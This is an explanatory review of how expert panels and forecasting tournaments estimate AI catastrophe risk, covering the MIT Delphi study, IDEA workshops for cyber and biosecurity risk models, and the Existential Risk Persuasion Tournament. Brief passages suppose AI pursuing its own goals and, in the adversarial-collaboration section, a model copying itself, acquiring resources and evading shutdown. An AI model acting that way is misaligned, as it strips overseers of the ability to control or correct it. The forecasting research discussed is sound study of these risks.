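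The experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven kinds of actor (such as AI developers, regulators and users) were to each risk, and how responsible each actor was for dealing with it.

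The first, second and third rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the organisers showed the experts histograms of the group's answers and the anonymous comments explaining them, and the experts could revise their own answers. A language model helped to summarise the comments. For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, the summary described a split between experts who thought the outcome unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic" and others who found it implausible with current systems. Experts could also read the twelve original comments.

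### What the panel answered

The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
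| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether by misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Mitigations reduced the estimate for every risk, but five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

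The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different draw of similar experts, but not how far those experts might be from the truth. They overlap so much that the order within the table is uncertain. The five also differ little in average severity, which ranges from 3.44 to 3.49.

The percentages are means, so a few very worried experts can lift one above 10% even if most raters are below it. This probably happened, because Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. For any given one of the 18 risks with a mean above 10%, most experts may have given a probability of 10% or less.

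The effect of mitigations is also hard to interpret. The estimates that fell most, by eight to ten percentage points, were relatively high to begin with. Saeri and colleagues say the experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, or the estimates may have fallen more because they started higher. The proportional reductions look more similar, ranging from about 39% for power centralisation to 58% for competitive dynamics. The scenario description was also deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a licensing system.

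### How far the answers moved

Saeri and colleagues don't report how much the estimates changed between rounds, so readers of the paper can't tell whether the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities started at, for example, 15% or 30%. Their data are online, so other researchers may be able to work this out.

The comments show that some experts changed their minds. One revised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading the other comments, concluding that racing could lead to severe harms through corner-cutting on safety. Another raised schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to the risks of many AI agents interacting. Others kept their ratings, including an expert on false information who wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The organisers selected these excerpts partly for clarity and distinctness, so it's unclear from them how common either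 reaction was.

The organisers also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them alone. An unchanged answer could mean that the expert had read the comments and disagreed, or had just clicked through to the next page. The sea-level study that Beard and colleagues discuss hid the first answers, which created the opposite risk that a careless answer would look like a change of mind.

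Sparing the experts effort made sense because each risk required ten numbers on severity and 28 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks, so a full set of answers would have taken roughly 320 entries, not counting comments.

Saeri and colleagues gave up some detail to limit the burden on participants. They kept weapons and cyberattacks as one category, though it ranges from states building autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. An official choosing between export controls and limits on public chatbots would want separate ratings for these. The researchers also asked for one rating of responsibility, rather than separate ratings of who could act, who should act and whose failure to act would let the harm happen.

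### Who took part and who left

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds, a good completion rate for such a long survey. The prospect of being one of the paper's 188 authors, many of whom were panel members, may have helped. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. These figures match the number of experts who claimed each field at the start, including people who later left, so fewer may have answered in November.

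Recruitment probably matters more than dropout. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for 826 people they invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Most of the other panelists probably nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks.

Suppose the 58 people who left early would have put dangerous capabilities at 10% and everyone else averaged 21.5%. Including them would lower the average only to about 19%. If the 663 people who didn't respond to an invitation would have said 5%, and the 163 who did averaged 21.5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 8%. Nobody knows what the nonrespondents believe, so the second calculation only shows how far their absence could have skewed the estimate.

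The panel may lean towards worry. Experts needed a record of work on AI governance or risk to qualify, and people who think AI is mostly harmless seldom choose that career. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and note that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Only nine members worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government.

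### Why eighteen risks of 10% don't make 85%

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

Saeri and colleagues reject this calculation because they never asked for the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, adds that the categories overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon and killed two million people, that event would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the AI company had rushed the model's release to beat a rival, it could also count under competitive dynamics.

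The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how correlated the risks are. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly wrong. In that case each of the 18 catastrophes has an independent 50% chance of happening, and otherwise none of them can happen. Each risk still has a 10% probability, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 20%. The panel's answers are compatible with this model, with the one that gives 85%, and with many in between.

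The objection to adding up the risks is sound, but officials still need an overall figure, which matters most for deciding how much to spend on AI safety overall. The organisers could have got it by asking one more question, about the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030. The answers would also have helped check the experts' other estimates, since an expert who gives one risk a 20% chance can't consistently give "any of them" 10%.

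### What counted as a catastrophe

A risk could reach the catastrophic level in any of ten areas of harm, for example by causing more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state or a global breakdown of trust in what is true. Saeri and colleagues concede that these are not equally bad. A reader can't tell whether the 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information mostly reflects expected deaths, financial losses or damage to democracy.

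The monetary threshold may explain much of this. The organisers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion a year. In a pilot with six experts, they found that some AI-related risks already cost more than that, so they raised the level to $100 billion. The upper limit for "severe" losses stayed at $10 billion, and one expert asked how to classify a loss between the two figures. The same expert pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing a year's work would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

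The organisers also did not make it fully clear whether losses had to come from one event. Comments on four risks, perhaps all by one person, refer to a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. That figure is not on the published scale, but it adds up to $100 billion over five years. Anyone who added up losses this way could give catastrophe a high probability because they expected AI-assisted fraud to continue. According to one of these comments, AI financial scams have already passed $20 billion a year.

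The estimates also depend on how much of the harm is attributed to AI. Commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post by study co-author Slattery, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. He suggested that if they would not change much, the experts may have been describing existing dangers that AI is now simply part of. A panel member also asked whether the organisers wanted the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. For example, one expert called environmental harm already severe without AI, so a panel that counted all of it would give a much higher figure than one that counted only what data centres add.

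The weakest headline claim is that all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. One of the 24 is harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the ten areas covered. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts because the experts interpreted the questions inconsistently. One panel member thought the risk was more than 99.999% likely to amount to nothing.

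### Forecasts without scores

The organisers didn't use seed questions or select experts for their forecasting records. Saeri and colleagues say they needed specialists to tell 24 technical risks apart, and accept that the probabilities may be less well calibrated than those of proven forecasters. They describe their averages as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which for an estimate of 10% would allow anything from 1% to 100%.

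Outcomes by 2030 won't show much about how accurate the panel's estimates were. Governments will almost certainly do something about AI risk, so neither scenario will match events exactly, and someone would have to judge whether trust had broken down globally. Even if the outcomes were clear, five years without a catastrophe would barely count against the panel. For each risk, that result is only 1.1 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under the panel's 10%.

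Because the estimates have not been scored against outcomes, it is harder to justify their strongest use, which is to argue that the risks require action. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, says that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. It cites guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which cover dams, and the US Army Corps of Engineers. But a footnote describes the averages as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and 10% as a reference level for comparing risks. It adds that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across that line. Engineers can compare a dam's estimated failure rate with a record of past failures, but nobody can yet do that for these 24 risks.

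The answers were also seven months old when the paper appeared, or nine months old if an expert had not revised a September answer. News since then matters more than the shorter time left before the deadline, which would have lowered a steady 10% risk only to about 8.6% by June 2026. The paper cites a 2026 report in *Time* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had dropped its main safety pledge. This came after the experts had finished and bears directly on what "business as usual" means. Saeri and colleagues suggest questioning experts repeatedly as AI capabilities change.

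### What an official could use

The study is more useful for comparing risks than for judging how large any of them is, because a general tendency to worry among the experts would raise all the estimates. Even the comparisons need care, since different experts rated different risks. The 34 people who rated environmental harm may be more pessimistic in general than the 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks.

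All 272 experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, with 23.5%. Both also ranked near the top on severity, so they have the strongest case for priority. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this ranking but twentieth on severity, perhaps because people worry about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

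The panel agreed most on who should act. For nearly every risk, the median expert rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4 or 5 out of 5, and governments, regulators and standards bodies usually scored as high. The panel rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. The organisers declared a consensus when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it (the supplement says 50%). The vulnerability ratings met this test in 81% of cases with a median of 5, but in only 14% of cases where the median was "moderately vulnerable". Part of that difference comes from the test itself. Because 5 is the top of the scale, a median of 5 means at least half the experts answered 5, which already meets most of the second condition.

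An official can't tell from these ratings which safeguards to require, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A government would need a separate exercise for that, such as the online Delphi that Romanosky and colleagues ran.

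## Expert workshops that feed risk models

A member of the MIT panel who put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 20% was combining guesses about how capable AI would become, who would misuse it and how well defences would hold. Readers can't tell which guess mattered most or which to revise when news arrives. Other researchers ask experts about each part separately and combine the answers in a risk model, which calculates how likely and how harmful a particular chain of events is. They often collect the answers using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate).

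### Four questions and a discussion

For each unknown quantity, organisers ask the expert for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best estimate. The expert then says, on a scale from 50% to 100%, how likely the true value is to fall between the lowest and highest. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) suggests practising by estimating tomorrow's noon temperature.

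The order matters because people who start with a best estimate tend to anchor on it. Experts choose their own confidence level because earlier research found that this makes them less overconfident. Organisers then convert all the ranges to the same level, usually 80%:

lower end = best − (best − lowest) × 80 / confidence

upper end = best + (highest − best) × 80 / confidence

Suppose Farah expects 30 attacks of a given kind next year, thinks 20 and 60 are the plausible extremes, and is 60% confident that the number will fall between them. Converted to 80% confidence, her range runs from about 17 to 70. She sees the converted range before the second round and can change it if it doesn't match what she believes.

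When the question is the probability of a single event, organisers ask only for a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues accept in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the lowest and highest estimates then have no precise meaning. They ask for them mainly because doing so makes people think harder about the best estimate.

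Experts first answer alone. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers and reasons without names, and the experts discuss them in person, on a call or by email. Each expert then gives a final answer in private, and an analyst combines the final answers mathematically.

Hanea and colleagues argue that direct discussion clears up misunderstandings that Delphi's written feedback can leave in place. Discussion removes some anonymity, because people who defend an estimate may reveal that it is theirs. But the final answers stay anonymous, so experts can change their minds without embarrassment. IDEA organisers don't seek consensus, and they can aggregate the answers however they like, including with weights from Cooke's classical model.

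The best evidence on accuracy comes from a study of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) asked people 14 questions about future sea temperatures, starfish numbers, fish catches and similar quantities, and later checked the answers to 13 of them. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value about 69% of the time before discussion and about 77% afterwards. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of the gains came from correcting blunders. One participant cut an estimate of 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6 during the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14.

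The combined estimates improved less. When a group's best estimate changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. No control group revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time. The same caveat applies to the geopolitical forecasting tournament that Hanea and colleagues analysed, in which most people who changed their minds moved towards what eventually happened.

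Both studies lost many participants. In the five-week reef study, 76 people completed the first round and 58 the second, and most of those who left said they had taken on too much work. In the four-year tournament, eight of the 150 participants returned every year. Losing people doesn't necessarily ruin the estimate, though, because reef groups of five to nine were as accurate as all 58 participants combined.

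### Splitting a cyberattack into factors

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of different attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected loss per year: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

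If 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50%, the loss would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Errors multiply in the same way, so experts who overestimated every factor by 50% would overestimate the loss about fivefold.

Experts estimate the chance that an attacker completes each step of an attack, given that the attacker has completed the one before. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the attack succeeds. If an attack needs seven steps and each has an 80% chance, it succeeds 21% of the time. Raising each chance to 90% more than doubles that, to 48%.

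The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies, and had a specialist review each model. To measure AI capability in a way that would still apply to future systems, they chose two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark to represent five levels of capability.

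For each factor and task, the expert estimates the factor's value if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI that could solve that task and every easier one. The estimates form a table with a row for each factor and a column for each task. When a new AI system appears, an analyst finds the hardest task it can solve and uses the estimates in that column.

A 2025 pilot, also led by Murray, used IDEA to link Cybench scores to just one factor. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say they want the full version to give regulators estimates they can compare with a legal limit, for example that a model scoring above a certain level would be 90% likely to push expected yearly damage above $1 billion. US aviation rules already set a limit of this kind, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion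 flight hours.

### Fifty estimates per expert

The team used human experts for only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small companies. That model has ten factors, so five levels of capability required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason. The experts gave their estimates twice, with an online workshop led by superforecasters between the rounds. Murray and colleagues say a process like this takes weeks or months, even though they left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

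The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. All nine reportedly gave two rounds of estimates. The heavy workload may have affected recruitment more than dropout, since about four in five of those invited never started. Judging by the reef study, nine is a reasonable group size, but one expert with unusual estimates can have a large effect on the average damage estimate.

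A few answers suggest that some experts lost track of the task. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the value without AI. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels, which could reflect fatigue or a sincere view that better AI wouldn't help with that factor.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about chances of success, partly because probabilities can't go above 100%, while numbers of attackers have no such limit. Disagreement about attackers and damage grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts further from the group average gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38.

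To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Each simulated loss therefore reflects one expert's view of the whole attack, which avoids the problem with multiplying medians.

### Simulated experts

If all nine risk models were as large as the ransomware one, nine experts would have to write 8,100 estimates over two rounds. The team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make the estimates for the other eight risk models. It answered as five fictional cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The team ran only one round because a second hadn't improved the language model's estimates in early tests. A human specialist then looked for implausible answers.

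The researchers could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total loss would be 0.3³, or about 3%, of the human figure. This compounding probably explains why the human panel's estimate of how much AI raises the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The simulated panel also sometimes gave a more capable AI a smaller effect than a less capable one, which contradicts the question's setup.

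In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected loss compared with no AI, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. Estimates were generally even higher for an AI that could solve every benchmark task. In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, 2025 AI lowered the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools would get in the way of skilled attackers.

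The arithmetic also contributed to the fall. For quantities, the researchers fitted a curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best estimate and a and b are the ends of the curve. With a best estimate of 10, the mean is 23.5 if the curve runs from 1 to 100, and 10.8 if it runs from 5 to 20. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, so the expected loss could drop even when the best estimate hadn't changed.

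Murray and colleagues think the models can help to set priorities, but recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. That limit is sensible because a regulator couldn't base a legal threshold on estimates that differ tenfold depending on who gives them. The models could already help a security agency see which stages of an attack AI might make easier. They provide little information about catastrophe, however, because they measure average yearly losses in dollars, and the researchers acknowledge that people struggle to account for rare, extreme damage when they estimate an average.

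### Epidemic risk, conditional on what AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) summarises a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them directly for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose. It then asked how their answers would change in 13 scenarios about what language models could do, and with various safeguards in place. The table gives the median expert's answers.

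| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. The safeguards were protections against people tricking AI models into giving dangerous answers, a requirement to keep the most advanced models proprietary, and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

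*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that safeguards would lower the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added in that scenario. The full paper's abstract mentions the 0.4% after a different estimate, 1.5%, so readers could wrongly conclude that safeguards would cut the risk by almost three quarters from 1.5%. The 0.4% also assumes that all the measures are in place, so it doesn't apply when an official can require only DNA screening.

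The survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a *TIME* story republished by Wish Pittsburgh. The median respondent thought AI wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030. In April 2025, tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed that OpenAI's o3 model already had, more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

### How a conditional table can replace an update

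The panel's 1.5% was still usable after its timing forecast failed, because it had never depended on when AI would pass the test. An unconditional forecast is an average over two possibilities:

risk = p × (risk if the capability arrives) + (1 − p) × (risk if it doesn't)

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will pass the virology test by early 2026, and puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17%, or about 0.3%. When AI passes the test, her forecast should rise to 1.5%, and nobody has to question her again to update it.

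A one-off elicitation that asks for conditional forecasts can therefore stay useful longer than one that asks only for an overall probability. An official in April 2025 could have replaced 0.3% with 1.5% on the day the test results came out. The benchmark columns in the cyber models work the same way.

### Where the table stops working

A later survey by the institute suggests that this update would have been too large. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about human-caused outbreaks in 2028. The median estimate was still 0.3%, although the survey took place after August 2025, months after AI had passed the virology test. The question also covered outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate. The respondents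 may have been more sceptical than the earlier ones, or unaware of the test result. But if most experts had believed what the earlier table implied, the median should have been much closer to 1.5%.

More likely, the earlier panel expected AI to pass the test after 2030 and would have taken a pass by early 2026 as a sign of very fast progress in general, including in how much AI could help someone in a laboratory. AI then passed the test without providing much of that help. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks, with internet access for everyone and language models for one group. Parry and colleagues' median respondent expected 12% to succeed with only the internet and 27% with language models as well. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

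One panel underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, and another overestimated how much AI would help people do the work. The 1.5% estimate depended on the assumption that an AI that does well on the test would also help people do the work, and that assumption is weak.

Estimates seem steadier when they are conditioned on something closer to the harm. After the trial results were known, Parry and colleagues went back to the panel and asked what the risk would be if half the novices in a future trial succeeded at the tasks. The median answer was 1.3%, close to the earlier panel's 1.25% for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The two conditions aren't identical, but both describe what people could do with AI. The median estimate was 0.7% for a future trial in which the success rate was 25% with language models and 5% without.

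Conditional tables also leave out combinations of capabilities. The institute thinks AI has probably met another of its 13 conditions, which concerned long written answers about biological risks. The experts estimated that some of the other capabilities would have about as large an effect as the virology test, but they judged each one separately, so their answers don't show what the risk is when AI has two at once. The second capability would add little if both are signs of the same general progress, but the risk could be well above 1.5% if each removes a different obstacle.

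The cyber tables also have gaps. An AI that solves a hard task but fails an easier one doesn't fit any column, and the tables can't distinguish between AI systems that solve every task in the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. Criminals also change their methods. The researchers describe a ransomware group that used to encrypt and steal its victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them. They expect to have to update the models constantly and replace some of them.

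Organisers have to ask the experts again when the world has changed in ways the table doesn't cover. Parry and colleagues did so three months after their first survey, and 65 of the 77 respondents answered. After seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

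## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its scored results

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of about eight in their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, while superforecasters and biosecurity experts gave similar answers about AI and epidemics. Participants also forecast nearer-term events, and 38 of those questions have now been resolved, so the institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters were also the most worried about AI.

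### Four stages and three kinds of payment

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in another of the institute's posts, reverses the two numbers but also lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so Williams's count must be right. The superforecasters had earned the title by forecasting short-run geopolitical questions. The experts were volunteers; about 500 people applied, and research assistants identified those with expertise in AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk.

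*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which the institute's research director explains the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons over the four stages. Everyone answered the questions on extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run ones. The institute's total of 172 questions apparently counts each date (such as 2030, 2050 and 2100) separately.

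Accuracy is fairly easy to reward when a question resolves within a few years. The institute held back part of its grant for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. It also paid cash prizes for persuasion to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

Paying for accuracy does not work for questions about 2100, because nobody changes a forecast today for a small bonus in 78 years. For the long-run questions, the institute used a version of the reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions were. Karger told Rodriguez about a test of the idea in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. The organisers paid one third for accuracy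 and one third for matching superforecasters' forecasts, and offered the rest no incentive. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group.

The tournament's headline figures, however, are the probabilities participants gave as their own beliefs, and nobody earned anything for these on the long-run questions.

### The estimates

Hadshar lists the median forecasts for AI, with the experts limited to those who specialised in it.

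| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Even the experts' 0.35% for 2030 is far below the MIT panel's double-digit figures for the same year, but much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, while the MIT panel's was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

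The experts did not give higher estimates than the superforecasters for every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, for which there is a long record, at about 0.004%. For extinction from nuclear war, the nuclear experts estimated roughly 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%.

The gap on AI does not come mainly from different forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060 and the median expert by 2046. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap from ninefold to sixfold.

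Participants who were better at predicting the others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on reciprocal scoring, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the expert figure comes from five people. If reciprocal scoring is a good proxy for accuracy, this is a reason to worry less. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, so the superforecasters' advantage seems to reflect familiarity with their peers more than an ability to predict the future.

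### Who left, and how little the others moved

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, or about 17 and 41 people. The three-round MIT panel lost 21% of its participants.

Several participants described the strain in the same comments. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on an early forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for teammates to respond, by which time the details were no longer fresh. The team felt like "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another kept wanting to set up calls because typed comments seemed inadequate for such complicated arguments.

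Estimates of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 fell during the tournament. Superforecasters went from 0.5% in the first stage to 0.38% at the end, and AI experts went from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times higher, compared with 12 times at the start. Karger puts little weight on the change. The statistical test behind it treats the forecasts as independent, although the forecasters had been talking to each other for months. News about AI safety, as well as persuasion, may have changed their estimates.

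Dropout makes it harder to tell how much forecasts changed during the tournament. The final medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they must include forecasts from people who had already stopped taking part and could no longer update. Karger concedes that this could hide some updating, though he thinks the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much. On the shorter-run questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for the institute to measure change at all.

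Karger and colleagues conclude in their journal article that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm their existing views on questions where the risk of being proved wrong was remote. In support of the second explanation, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

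The tournament led the institute to change the format of its next study, on nuclear risk. It dropped the four months of online debate and planned to survey 100 experts, perhaps with another survey later. Karger also planned to ask fewer questions.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

One possible explanation for the lack of movement is that the tournament spread people's attention over too many subjects. Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 by having 22 people work only on AI for eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent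 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well, because each side could summarise the other's case accurately. The organisers had hoped the two camps would expect different things to happen by 2030, so that events could settle the argument. They asked participants to propose "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. Answering one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

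One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but they gave this only about a 1% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, as they expect, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%, because the 0.1% already averages over both results. So a sceptic can be open to evidence and still expect to hold almost the same estimate in 2030.

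The two groups' long-term forecasts were closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in population or wellbeing, at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

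Scientists in other fields also often fail to change an opponent's mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed scholars who had tried an adversarial collaboration said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% called it complicated. Many of them had run studies together and had new data to discuss, while the participants debating AI risk had mostly arguments.

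### Thirty-eight answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered AI benchmarks, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. That is about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

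Combining the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule that assumed no change. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

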